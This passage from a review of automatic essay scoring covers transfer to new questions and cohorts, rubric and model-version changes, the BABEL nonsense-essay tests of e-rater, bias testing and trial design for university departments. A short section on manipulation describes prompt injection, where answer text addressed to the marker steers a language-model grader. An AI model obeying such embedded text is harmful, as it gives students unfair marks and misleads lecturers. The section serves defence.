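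Scorers designed for new questions therefore tend to use features that mean much the same on any question, such as the number of spelling errors. PAES, a neural scorer from 2020, replaces each word of the essay with its part of speech, so that "the court rejected the claim" becomes article, noun, verb, article, noun. It combines patterns learned from these tags with hand-chosen features. Several later neural scorers have kept such features, though most neural scorers for familiar questions don't use them.

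Simple methods can be hard to beat when the question is new. In the 2013 competition, Dzikovska and colleagues found that scoring by word overlap did better than every entry on new Beetle questions when the only labels were correct and incorrect. A complex scorer can learn more about the training questions, but much of what it learns is useless or misleading on another question. This probably applies to essays too, although the result comes from short answers and older systems.

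A scorer that uses only general features cannot detect whether an essay answers the question, because a competent essay on the wrong topic has much the same pattern of nouns and verbs as one on the right topic. Later designs, such as ProTACT (2023), also compare the essay with the question.

Another method, from 2018, uses general features only as a starting point. A scorer trained on other questions ranks the new essays by these features, and the program labels the very good ones 1 and the very poor ones 0. It then trains a new scorer on the labelled essays, using words specific to the question. The new scorer marks the remaining essays, most of which fall in between. In a contract law module, it might learn that the names of certain cases appear mainly in strong essays, without a lecturer marking any of the new essays. But if fluent essays that get the law wrong are labelled as very good,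 the new scorer will learn to give high marks for the same errors.

### Borrowing answers from a similar question

Marked answers to a closely related question can help score a new question that has few of its own. In *Leveraging Auxiliary Data from Similar Problems to Improve Automatic Open Response Scoring*, Rivera-Bergollo, Baral and colleagues tested this on an online mathematics platform. One question asked students to solve 5 log(x + 4) = 10 and explain their steps, and had 45 marked answers. A similar question used log₂(1 − x) = 4 and had 43. The scorer gave each new answer the mark of the most similar marked answer.

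AUC measures how well a scorer separates answers with different marks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding 40 answers from the similar question raised the AUC by about 0.07 on average, while adding 40 from five randomly chosen questions raised it by less than 0.01. Similarity therefore mattered much more than the number of answers, although the experiment covered only one question.

The questions in this experiment were almost identical, which limits its use for examinations, because students, like the scorer, may have seen last year's answers. A scorer can also fail on closely related questions if the right answer changes, as it did in the biology questions that Agarwal and colleagues used. They report the scorer's accuracy on the third question, before any new marking, as 21% in one place and 66% in another. Marking every answer as correct would also have given 66%.

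### Next year's students

Most studies divide one collection of answers at random into a training set and a test set, so the students in both sets had the same lectures, sat the same examination and usually had the same markers. Next year's students may have different lectures, a different examination and different markers.

Suppose that a lecturer illustrates osmosis with salt, and 36 of 120 students write about salt in their answers. A random split puts about two-thirds of those answers in a training set of 80 and the rest in the test set, so the scorer meets the wording before the test. The next year a colleague uses sugar instead, and 30% of students write about sugar. If the scorer is right on 90% of answers with familiar wording and 60% of answers with unfamiliar wording, the random split gives an accuracy of 90%, but accuracy the next year is

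0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%

A university can get a more realistic estimate by training on earlier years and testing on the latest one. If the questions stay the same, this measures the effect of new students and teaching, and of any new markers. To measure the effect of new questions, the university can train on all the questions but one, test on that one, and repeat this for each question. If both the students and the questions will be new next year, it needs to test on answers from a later year to questions that were not used in training.

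A test on one later year is still only one example of a change of year, however many students it includes. If the scorer's true accuracy varies between years, the uncertainty in its estimated average accuracy is roughly

√(year-to-year variance ÷ number of years + p(1 − p) ÷ number of answers)

where p is the accuracy. Suppose that accuracy averages 80% and varies between years with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Testing on 300 answers from one year gives a standard error of 5.5 points, whereas 100 answers from each of three years give 3.7.

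Agarwal and colleagues recommend reusing answers from previous years, but they did not test this on a later year. They randomly divided students from several universities and periods, so the training and test sets contained a similar mixture. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues tested their biology scorers on pupils who answered two years after the training pupils. Their results are a better guide to how a scorer will do with a new cohort, although they do not show how much of the error came from the change of cohort. The gap between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan in Corsi and colleagues' study suggests that moving to another university can matter more than moving to another year.

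### A new rubric

A trained scorer keeps applying the standard it learned, even after the department changes its rubric. *When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could learn to follow rubrics in general. The researchers used 500 American school essays that people had marked on six critical-thinking rubrics, covering skills such as using counterarguments and drawing conclusions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four of the rubrics, with each rubric's text in the input, then tested it on new essays with the other two.

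The fine-tuned model chose the correct level out of five for 40% of the marks, compared with 37% without fine-tuning. Its accuracy rose to 44% when it also learned to assess six general qualities of essays, such as how clearly they stated their main point. It reached 47% when the training data included human marks for the test essays on the old rubrics. OpenAI's GPT-5, with no training on any of the essays, reached 53%. These figures do not show how much the change of rubric reduced accuracy, because none of the models had trained on the rubrics in the test.

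A prompted model has an advantage when the criteria change, because a lecturer can replace the rubric in its instructions. But Corsi and colleagues' results with university rubrics suggest that the new rubric may not change the marks much. A department that revises its criteria would be wise to have both staff and the model mark some essays under the old and new versions, and check that the machine marks move in the same direction as the human ones.

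### A new version of the model

A company can change the model behind a marking tool without renaming the tool, and the changed model may respond differently to the same instructions from a lecturer. Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite a 2024 study by Pack and colleagues in which the reliability of GPT-4's marks for essays by English learners fell from 0.843 to 0.779 over 90 days. An unannounced update could explain the fall, but the figures do not prove that one happened, because a model's marks can also vary between runs.

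Comparisons between named versions show how much an update could change marks. Kay and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-4o the same rubric and used a separate conversation for each essay. GPT-5.1 Instant's marks were 4.8 lower on average. If every mark fell by that much, and marks were evenly spread within degree classes ten marks wide, almost half the students would drop a class. A newer model can be better in general and still need different instructions, as Claude Opus 4.5 may have on the anaemia question.

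A university can avoid unannounced changes by running a downloadable model on its own computers, or reduce the risk by paying for access to a fixed version. But companies withdraw old versions, so a course that relies on a commercial model will eventually have to repeat its tests. Monitoring can catch changes between tests.

### Students who write with AI help

Scorers trained on unaided writing may treat good prose as a sign of good work. Suppose a scorer adds up to five marks for clear organisation and varied vocabulary, and weak essays used to earn one of these while strong essays earned all five. If every student now has a chatbot improve the prose, weak essays gain four marks and strong essays gain none. Human markers may start to give less credit for good prose, but a trained scorer's weights stay the same until someone retrains it.

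Students' use of AI help could also make scoring errors less independent. If 40 students in a class of 120 get similar explanations from the same chatbot, and the scorer misjudges that explanation, it may give all 40 the wrong mark. A test set of older answers would contain few examples of the wording, so accuracy measured on that set would not reveal the problem.

Corsi and colleagues and Kay and colleagues do not separate essays written with AI help from those written without it, so their results provide no direct evidence on these effects. A direct test would have the same students write some answers with AI and some without, and compare the scorer's errors on the two sets. Even if those errors were equally small, the marks for assisted work might be a weaker measure of what the students understood, because human and machine markers can agree closely on the quality of an essay that a chatbot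 largely wrote.

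## Rewards for style, unequal treatment and manipulation

A scorer can agree closely with human markers while relying on different evidence. Students who know more tend to write longer essays with a wider vocabulary, so a scorer that measures length and vocabulary will look accurate on ordinary work. It becomes less accurate when students tailor their writing to it, and even on ordinary work it may be less accurate for some groups of students than for others.

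### Signs of quality

Ellis Page, who built Project Essay Grade, called the quality that a marker cares about a "trin" and the countable stand-in for it a "prox". *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) recounts his example of diction. Writers with good diction probably use fewer everyday words, so a program can count the words that are not on a list of common ones. Les Perelman, a critic of automatic scoring who directed writing programmes at MIT, compares such stand-ins to the books in a house, because someone who owns many books is probably well read, but anyone can buy books in bulk.

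Suppose length correlates at 0.6 with the human marks on a set of essays. A scorer that only counts words would then correlate with those marks as highly as many pairs of university markers correlate with each other. If the weaker students learn that the scorer rewards length and write long essays, the correlation could fall to zero without any change in the scorer.

Commercial scorers combine many features, but several of e-rater's have been surface features of the writing. According to Perelman, e-rater measures vocabulary by the rarity and average length of the words, and organisation and development by the number and average length of the essay's sections. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2008 finding that content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variance in scores from Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater. Mark Shermis, an advocate of automatic scoring, once ran Lincoln's Gettysburg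 Address through several early scorers. The speech has only 271 words, and it received 2s and 3s.

### Experts try to fool e-rater

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed e-rater, tested it for this weakness. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, asked experts in writing, language technology and related fields to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a critical 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), human readers came within one point of each other on 92% of the essays, but e-rater came within one point of the readers on only 65%.

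The experts found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. Some essays that earned a 6 repeated whole paragraphs, and others echoed the question and agreed with it instead of analysing it. Essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions scored too low.

The experts wrote these essays to cause errors, so the 65% doesn't show how accurate e-rater is on ordinary essays. It does show that e-rater and the readers were responding to different things. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might fail as the only marker in a high-stakes test. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that ETS then added flags that send repetitive essays straight to human markers.

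NCTE also describes a second study by Powers's group, which compared human and e-rater scores with other evidence of students' writing ability, such as their grades in courses with a lot of writing. The human scores correlated better with this evidence, though both correlations were low. Few studies of automatic scoring have used a standard other than human marks.

### Nonsense essays and ETS's reply

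In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which turns up to three key words into mostly grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays includes the phrase "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". Perelman submitted its essays to an ETS practice website, where e-rater scored them as GRE essays. The 38 scores ranged from 4 to 6 out of 6, and 16 essays got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long. Another essay got 0 and a warning that it was too long to score accurately, according to Perelman in *BABEL Generator*.

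ETS researchers had meanwhile tested a milder trick, replacing up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objected that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, then repeated Perelman's experiment on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 without flagging any. The vocabulary was so strange that its feature values did not overlap with those of genuine essays. But e-rater multiplied each feature by its weight and added the results, so an absurdly high value for vocabulary raised the score.

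Cahill and colleagues trained a second program to recognise BABEL essays from the same features. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays, about half of them genuine. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real examinations, it flagged 90. Human markers had given 89 of those the lowest score or judged them unscorable.

Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because no student can run BABEL in an examination hall. Students can, however, memorise rare words and learn to write at length, and the detector would probably miss essays that contain only some of this. Cahill and colleagues accept that nonsense mixed with reasonable text may be harder to detect. Perelman seems right on this point. The detector recognises the output of one program, and the 2016 version of e-rater still gave that output mostly 3s, 4s and 5s. But the BABEL tests do not show how often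 real candidates gain from padding. They also used e-rater alone, whereas in the real GRE a person also reads every essay, and a second person reads it if the first person's score differs too much from e-rater's.

### Language features in the three-university marks

Language models respond to meaning, so BABEL essays would probably not get high marks from a current one, but the models may still give style more weight than a lecturer would. In their three-university study, Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including word count, vocabulary, sentence structure and spelling errors. Human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, while the combined marks of the three models correlated reliably with 20.

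Many of these features are correlated, so the researchers condensed them into six scales. Together, the six scales and the student's university explained 38.5% of the variance in the combined machine marks, but only 11.1% of the variance in the human marks.

Averaging the models' marks accounts for about 5 of the 27 percentage points in the gap between the machine and human figures. For single models, features and university accounted for 32.0% to 36.5% of the variance in marks. Suppose they account for 34%, other things that the models share for 50%, and each model's own quirks for 16%. Averaging three models cuts the last part to about 5% of the original variance and leaves the rest unchanged, so the share due to features and university rises to 34 ÷ (34 + 50 + 5) = 38%. Averaging several human marks for each assignment would probably have raised the human figure too.

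Features and university moved the human and machine marks by almost the same amount, although they accounted for 11.1% of the variance in the human marks and 38.5% in the machine marks. By a rough calculation from the published results, the human marks had a standard deviation (SD) of about 10 and the combined machine marks one of about 6, so these percentages correspond to about 12 and 13 squared marks. The percentage is higher for the machine marks because they varied much less for other reasons. Even the single-model figures therefore do not mean that the models rewarded style three times as much as the human markers did.

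Corsi and colleagues think that the unexplained part of the human marks reflects judgements about content and the discipline, but some of it must be marker error. If two markers' scores correlated at 0.6, the features and university would explain 11.1 ÷ 0.6 = 18.5% of the variance in true scores. This is still well below the figure for any of the models, so marker error would not account for the whole difference.

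The table shows the average change in the mark for an increase of one SD on each of three scales. The figures are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Scale | Human mark | Combined machine mark |
|---|---|---|
| Length and density of information | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Range of vocabulary | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Length mattered most to the human markers, and the models rewarded it slightly less in absolute terms. Sentence complexity had a detectable effect only on the machine marks. But the human marks vary so much that the 95% interval for the effect of complexity on them runs from about −0.8 to 0.9 marks, so the lecturers may have responded to it almost as strongly as the models did.

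The pattern also differed between universities. The machine marks correlated more strongly than the human marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham. These are correlations, so if students who write complex sentences also argue better, a model could be rewarding the argument rather than the style. A more direct test would be to rewrite the same essays in plainer prose, keep the content, and have people and models mark both versions.

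Essays written by AI can help show whether a scorer rewards style over ideas, because their prose is fluent whatever the quality of the ideas. ETS reports that e-rater scored such essays higher than human markers did. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) also reports limitations in e-rater's scoring of essays that AI had written or heavily influenced, and calls for new features that capture deeper thinking.

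### How to test for unequal treatment

A scorer that rewards features more common in one group's writing may give that group higher marks than another group for equally good work. Comparing the average machine error in each group can be a misleading test for this if the scorer compresses marks. With the compression in Corsi and colleagues' combined marks, a group that averages 65 would get about 3.7 marks too few and a group that averages 60 would get the right marks on average, even if the models treated essays of the same quality identically.

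A better test compares students with the same human mark. The evaluator fits

machine mark = a + b × human mark + c × group

where "group" is 1 for students in the group of interest and 0 for the rest. The value of c is the difference in machine marks between students whose human marks are equal.

This test can also indicate bias where none exists, because human marks contain error. Suppose that true scores average 65 in group A and 60 in group B, and that two markers' marks would correlate at 0.6 within each group. A student from A with a human mark of 62 has an expected true score of 65 + 0.6 × (62 − 65) = 63.2. For a student from B with the same mark, it is 60 + 0.6 × (62 − 60) = 61.2. A perfect scorer would therefore give the student from A two marks more on average, which the test would count as bias. Averaging two independent human marks reduces this false gap to about 1.25 marks.

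Neither test can detect a bias that the scorer shares with the human markers. If lecturers mark one group two marks too low and the scorer has learned to do the same, c will be zero. A scorer that marked the group correctly would appear to mark it two marks too high.

### Differences by first language, ethnicity and gender

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the GRE. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) describe a comparison of e-rater and human scores by gender, ethnicity and country. For most groups, the average scores from e-rater and people were almost identical. But e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on the six-point scale than people did. It scored essays by African Americans, particularly men, lower than people did.

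The Chinese students' gain contradicts a common expectation. NCTE's statement warns that scoring by surface features penalises students whose first language is not English. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools had taught the Chinese students to memorise long passages, which e-rater rewarded as well-structured prose and human markers recognised as partly off topic. Perelman offers another explanation, based on the errors that e-rater misses. Research on Criterion found that it caught only about 40% of mistakes with articles ("a" and "the"), which many Mandarin speakers find difficult, and 25% of mistakes with prepositions. Scorers of this kind are much better at detecting non-standard verb forms, which are more common in African American English. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

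Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, used statistical analysis and human review to look for causes of the differences. They left open whether the fault lay with e-rater, the human markers or both. When the differences arose, ETS used e-rater only to check the human score, so the differences did not harm candidates' results. By 2020, according to Perelman, the GRE averaged the human and machine scores whenever they were close. A half-point difference would then move the final score by a quarter of a point.

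Language models may have a similar problem. Corsi and colleagues cite studies by Kwako and Ormerod (2024) and Yang and colleagues (2025) in which machine scores varied with gender, race and first language. The models could infer these characteristics from the text alone, and the differences were largest when the inference was correct. Removing names from essays therefore does not guarantee equal treatment.

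### Why a small test misses these differences

If a scorer gave each student whose first language is not English two marks too few, one in five of them would fall into a lower degree class, assuming that their marks were spread evenly within classes ten marks wide. On a course of 120 students with 20 in this group, that would be about four students.

In Corsi and colleagues' results, the combined machine marks for assignments with the same human mark had an SD of roughly 5. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then about

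5 × √(1/20 + 1/100) = 1.2 marks

and the 95% margin is 2.4 marks either way. A two-mark bias would reach statistical significance in only a little over a third of such classes. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the university would need about 350 students with the same mix of first languages. With a test set of 40 essays, seven of them from the smaller group, the margin is about 4 marks.

Collecting several essays from each student does not fully solve this, because the same habits of style recur in all of them. A university that finds no significant difference in one class should therefore report the margin of error rather than conclude that the scorer is fair. Testing many groups can also suggest bias where there is none. With ten independent comparisons of a fair scorer, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

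### Human markers have biases too

In early criticism of human marking, Perelman found in 2005 that scores on the essay in the SAT, an American college admissions test, rose strongly with length and that candidates lost no marks for factual errors. This is partly due to how testing companies train their markers. NCTE complains that machines appear to match people partly because the companies teach people to mark like machines, for instance by telling them not to judge whether information is accurate.

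Human markers, individually or as a group, also apply inconsistent criteria over time, which ETS (2013) calls "rater drift". This can accidentally lead to unequal treatment, for example if a lecturer marks one seminar group's essays before lunch and another's late at night.

Corsi and colleagues suggest using a scorer's marks as a fixed reference to help reveal such changes in marking, without affecting students' grades. If the same model, with the same instructions, gives two years' essays similar marks but the average human mark rises by four, the department may have become more generous. This only works if the scorer treats both years' writing alike, and a sudden increase in chatbot use could make the two years' marks incomparable.

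A university can also apply the equal-mark test to people by comparing a second marker with the first. If it finds a two-mark gap for an automatic scorer, it should find out whether its own lecturers produce a gap of the same size before deciding that human marking is fairer.

### Answers written to influence the scorer

Students who know that a machine will mark their work have a reason to tailor their writing to it. Corsi et al. and Kay et al. tested models on work that people had marked for the course, so the students had no such reason. A scorer could therefore be less accurate after a university adopts it than it was in these tests.

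Padding an answer with key terms is an old way to raise a score, and it works on some short-answer scorers. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Higgins and Heilman, who automatically altered students' answers and scored them with three of the best systems from the Kaggle short-answer contest. Some simple changes had a large effect, but its size varied greatly between systems. Higgins and Heilman concluded that a system's vulnerability cannot be judged from its design alone, so a university would have to test the scorer it plans to use.

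Language models have an additional weakness because they receive the marking instructions and the student's answer as one text. They may treat a sentence in the answer that is addressed to the marker as part of their instructions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *GradingAttack* that manipulated input could change the marks language models give to short answers.

The usual defence is to screen answers before scoring them. Vantage Learning says IntelliMetric is meant for answers written in good faith and typically returns a message instead of a score when an answer is unlike those it was trained on. Screening can catch crude manipulation, but a manipulated answer that otherwise looks ordinary may pass.

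Developers also tend to build a detector only after somebody has exposed a trick, as ETS did with repetition and then with BABEL. Cahill and colleagues tried a more general check, which measures how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. On four of the five examination tasks, the most coherent BABEL essays only matched the least coherent genuine ones. On the fifth, which asked candidates to compare two sources, the two kinds overlapped considerably, so a strict cut-off would also have flagged honest candidates.

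What happens to a flagged answer therefore matters as much as the detector's accuracy. In high-stakes tests, ETS sends flagged essays to a person, so an honest candidate loses only time. Cahill and colleagues suggest an automatic score of 0 where no person is available, as on a practice website. That would be unsafe for university work that counts towards a degree, because even their very accurate detector flagged one genuine essay that a human marker had given a 2.

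## Testing a scoring system before it is used

The three language models in the Cambridge-led study were far less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, so a department cannot rely on results from elsewhere and has to test a scorer on its own students' work. Most of the effort in such a trial goes into human marking, and the number of marked scripts limits what the department can conclude.

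### A trial in one department

Suppose a law department wants a language model to mark a contract law essay that 400 students write each year. Staff first write down how the mark will be used. If a lecturer will read every essay anyway and use the machine mark to check for marking mistakes, an error of eight marks wastes a few minutes. If the machine mark will normally stand, the same error may lower a student's degree class. Before anyone sees a result, the department then defines a serious error, such as a mark more than ten away from the right one, and decides how many it would tolerate.

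The trial scripts should be a random sample of the latest year's essays, including the late, very short and badly formatted ones. Essays from volunteers or ones that a lecturer considers typical may be easier to mark than the full range.

Two lecturers mark each script without seeing the machine's mark or each other's, because seeing another mark would influence their own. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), a report on automatic scoring in the state's school tests, describes the same precaution.

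The department then finalizes the model version, the instructions, the rubric and any adjustment to the marks, using other scripts for any tuning. It runs the scorer once on the trial scripts. Anyone who rewrites the instructions after seeing the results needs new scripts to test them.

The average of two careful markers' marks is sometimes far from the true score. If marks have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 and the markers correlate at 0.6, the average will be more than 10 marks off on about 2.5% of scripts. Even a perfect scorer would therefore appear to make some serious errors when compared with that average. A third lecturer should re-mark the scripts on which the machine and the markers disagree most, mixed with some on which they agree, without knowing which mark came from the machine.

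If the department reports errors by grade band and sorts scripts by a human mark, even a perfect scorer will seem harsh on Firsts, because some of the highest marks are too generous. If two people have marked each script, the department can avoid this by sorting the scripts by marker A's mark and comparing the scorer with marker B. If the scripts that A placed in the First class average 72 from B and 68 from the scorer, the scorer is about four marks harsher on strong work than a second marker would be. The department can make the same comparison for each group of students, and should give the margin of error each time.

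### The thresholds of 2012

The usual pass marks for a scorer come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer's *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). All three worked at ETS, and Williamson was also one of the researchers who tested e-rater for the GRE in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012). The framework has three main numerical tests:

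- QWK between the scorer and human markers is at least 0.70.
- This QWK is no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human markers.
- The standardised mean difference (SMD) between machine and human marks is no more than 0.15 in either direction.

The figure of 0.70 comes from the fact that a correlation of 0.70 squares to 0.49, which means the scorer accounts for about half the variation in the human marks (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023, *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*). According to *The effects of data size on Automated Essay Scoring engines*, the framework also recommends that two human markers agree at above 0.70 before anyone trains a scorer on their marks. Many university essay modules would probably not reach that level of agreement.

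Williamson and his co-authors wrote these guidelines for high-stakes tests in which automatic scoring complements human marking, so there is a human mark to compare against when the automatic scorer misjudges an essay. Texas applies the same thresholds to answers that no human reads, and a university might easily do so too.

An invented scorer shows how much can go wrong within the limits. Suppose that the law department's human marks average 60 with an SD of 10, and that its two markers agree at 0.78. The scorer's marks also average 60, but their SD is only 7, and they correlate at 0.75 with either marker's. QWK is then

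0.75 × (2 × 7 × 10) ÷ (7² + 10²) = 0.70

The scorer passes the first test. It is 0.08 below the human markers, so it also passes the second, and its SMD is zero. But if the marks are roughly bell-shaped, it gives a First to only about 8% of the class, while a human marker gives one to 16%. Of the essays that marker A gives a First, marker B also gives a First to about 60%, and the scorer does so for about 34%.

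This result is not very surprising, because none of the thresholds concerns a grade boundary and the SMD does not detect compression. The Cambridge-led project reached a similar conclusion in practice. Its report judged no system "good enough", although the best model matched normal human agreement at some institutions.

### Critics, and measures that allow for marking errors

One objection to QWK is that it depends on how the examiners combine two human marks. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, trained scorers on the school essays from the 2012 contest. On one question, a scorer trained and tested on the average of the two human marks reached a QWK of 0.66, which fails. With the same essays and human marks, using the sum instead of the average raised it to 0.74. Ordinary kappa, which counts only exact matches, generally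 fell when they used the sum, because the sum has more possible values and exact matches are less likely. Doewes and colleagues recommend looking at the full table of human and machine marks as well as QWK.

The comparison with human agreement has a different weakness, which is that the result depends on how reliable the markers are. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 answers with known true scores and markers of varying reliability. One fixed set of machine marks correlated at 0.69 with the average of two unreliable markers and at 0.86 with the average of two reliable ones. Subtracting the agreement between the markers did not solve the problem, as the scorer's lead over them still ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, and some nearly perfect scorers ranked below mediocre ones on this measure. A department with inconsistent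 marking could therefore easily approve a poor scorer.

Loukina and colleagues recommend a measure that removes the markers' errors from the calculation. Its name is proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against one marker − variance of that marker's errors) ÷ variance of true scores

A proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) of 1 means that the machine marks equal the true scores, and 0 means that they are no more accurate than giving everyone the average. In the simulation, PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 whichever markers the researchers used, close to the correct value of 0.80.

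For the law department's scorer, the mean squared error against one marker is 10² + 7² − 2 × 0.75 × 10 × 7 = 44. The two markers agree at 0.78, so of the variance of 100 in their marks, 78 comes from true scores and 22 from error. PRMSE is therefore 1 − (44 − 22) ÷ 78 = 0.72. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) suggests comparing this with the PRMSE of a second human marker, which is also 0.72 (1 − 22 ÷ 78).

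By this standard the scorer is exactly as accurate as a lecturer, although it awards half as many Firsts. PRMSE measures squared error, which can be small even when a scorer's marks are bunched too closely around the average. Unlike the older thresholds, PRMSE corrects for unreliable human marks, but a department still has to check the errors in each grade band.

Nobody has established a minimum acceptable value for PRMSE either. Casabianca and colleagues looked for one by adding random noise to the machine marks for a single two-mark question in an English test for schoolchildren. As PRMSE fell from 0.99 to 0.46, they checked how many pupils were placed in the same performance level, out of four, as human marks would have given them. On the full 32-question test, the share fell from 99.3% to 96.8%. On a test half as long, in which the question carried 8.7% of the marks, it fell from 98.8%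 to 90.0%. A university essay often carries at least half of a module's marks, so the same loss of accuracy would probably matter much more there.

The kind of error mattered too. On the shorter test, shifting the average mark until PRMSE was 0.66 moved about 8% of pupils to a different level, while spreading the marks too widely, with a PRMSE of 0.68, moved only about 1%.

For most departments, the practical obstacle is sample size. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-marked answers, or perhaps 500 if the two markers' scores correlate above 0.65. Suppose a trial has 60 scripts, and the correlation is 0.60 both between the two markers and between the scorer and each marker. If the scorer's marks have the ideal spread, PRMSE is 0.60² ÷ 0.60 = 0.60. But the 95% interval for the correlation between the markers runs from 0.41 to 0.74, and that uncertainty alone could put PRMSE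 anywhere from 0.49 to 0.88.

Even ETS has produced values that are hard to reconcile. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a QWK of 0.86, an SMD of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. If all three had been calculated on the same set of answers, the PRMSE would be at least 0.43, so they probably come from different sets.

### How many scripts a claim requires

If the law department tests 60 scripts and finds no serious error, the true rate could still be about 5%. The limit is the rate p at which 60 clean scripts in a row would happen only one time in twenty:

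(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 4.9%

In a cohort of 400, that would be about 20 students. The trial provides even weaker evidence about First-class scripts. If 15% of scripts are First-class, the trial contains only nine of them, and finding no serious errors in nine scripts is compatible with an error rate of 28%. The cohort has 60 First-class students, so up to 17 could get a seriously wrong mark.

The table shows how many scripts a department needs to claim, with 95% confidence, that serious errors are rarer than a given rate. The last column assumes that two people each spend about 15 minutes on every script, roughly the time Queen Mary's markers needed for a report without their system.

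| Claimed error rate | Scripts if none has a serious error | If one has | If two have | Marking time with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 30 hours |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 | 76 hours |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 152 hours |

The smallest trial in each row may also fail a scorer that is within the limit. A scorer that makes serious errors on 1% of scripts, well within the 5% limit, has a 45% chance of making at least one on 59 scripts and so failing. If the department marks 124 scripts and allows two errors, the chance of failing falls to 13%.

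To make the 5% claim about Firsts, the department needs 59 Firsts. A random sample would have to include about 390 scripts, almost the whole cohort, to contain that many. The department could instead use recorded marks to pick extra Firsts from earlier years. Two lecturers would have to re-mark these, because scripts chosen for their high marks are more likely than most to have been marked generously. The department should also leave the extra scripts out of its overall figures, because including them would over-represent Firsts.

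Queen Mary's system saved about nine and a half minutes per report. At that rate, a department with 400 scripts a year would save 63 hours annually. A trial of 124 scripts also takes 63 hours of marking, so the department would recover that time after one year. It can halve the extra marking by holding the trial in a year when staff mark everything as usual, because only the second marks are then additional work.

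A trial is harder to justify for a course of 120 students. The system would save 19 hours a year, but the smallest trial in the table takes 30 hours, or 15 if the scripts have already been marked once. The number of scripts needed depends mainly on the claim being tested, not on the size of the course. A small course that wants to use a scorer for marks that count may never save as much time as it spends showing that the scorer is safe, particularly if the model changes every year.

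A department can avoid wasting effort on a bad scorer by marking 20 scripts first and continuing only if the results are acceptable. If a scorer makes serious errors on a fifth of all scripts, a sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one such error.

### After the trial

The trial should include repeat runs, which need no extra human marking. The models in the University of Cambridge study gave stable marks, but a marking tool with other settings may be less consistent. The department can submit the same 30 scripts five times, on different days and in a different order each time, and count how many get marks in more than one degree class. If students will get the mark from a single run, the accuracy figures should also come from single runs.

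A department that pays for a fixed model version should record the version's exact name and planned withdrawal date. It can also keep 50 of the trial scripts as a check set and resubmit them every term. If marks for the same script normally vary by about one mark between runs, 50 scripts are enough to detect an average shift of half a mark. A shift of almost five marks, like the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in Kay and colleagues' study, would be obvious within an hour.

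When the model or the instructions change, the department can rerun the whole trial on the old scripts, which already have human marks, provided nobody has used those scripts to improve the new version. If the rubric changes, the old scripts need to be marked again. A new kind of question needs new scripts as well as new marks.

A check set of old essays cannot show whether this year's students write differently, so lecturers need to mark a random sample of current scripts to find out. *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems* (Singla, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) presents sampling as an alternative to two common extremes, using the scorer alone and having both people and the scorer mark every answer.

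In spring 2024, Texas's automatic scorer marked 9.7 million answers in the state's reading and writing tests, and about 72% of them received no human mark. Human markers scored a random sample of about 10% of answers, as well as answers that were unusual or that the scorer had marked with low confidence. Staff reviewed the agreement figures every day. During the test period, they also retrained the scorer on human marks from the random sample and held back 15% of the answers to test the new version. The Texas Education Agency reports results for each student group as well as overall.

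The random part of such a sample matters most, because people who check only the scripts that a scorer marks with low confidence will miss any that it marks wrongly with high confidence.

For the law department, a 10% sample is 40 scripts, and marking them twice takes about 20 of the 63 hours it hoped to save. Texas, by comparison, had at least 30,000 randomly chosen answers for each question. If machine and human marks typically differ by 7 marks, the margin of error for the average difference is about 2 marks. The department's sample would therefore reveal a large change within a year, but it would take several years to reveal a small one. The department should decide in advance how it will respond to a bad result. For example, it could mark another 40 scripts after one serious error and return to human marking after a second.

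### Reading a vendor's claim

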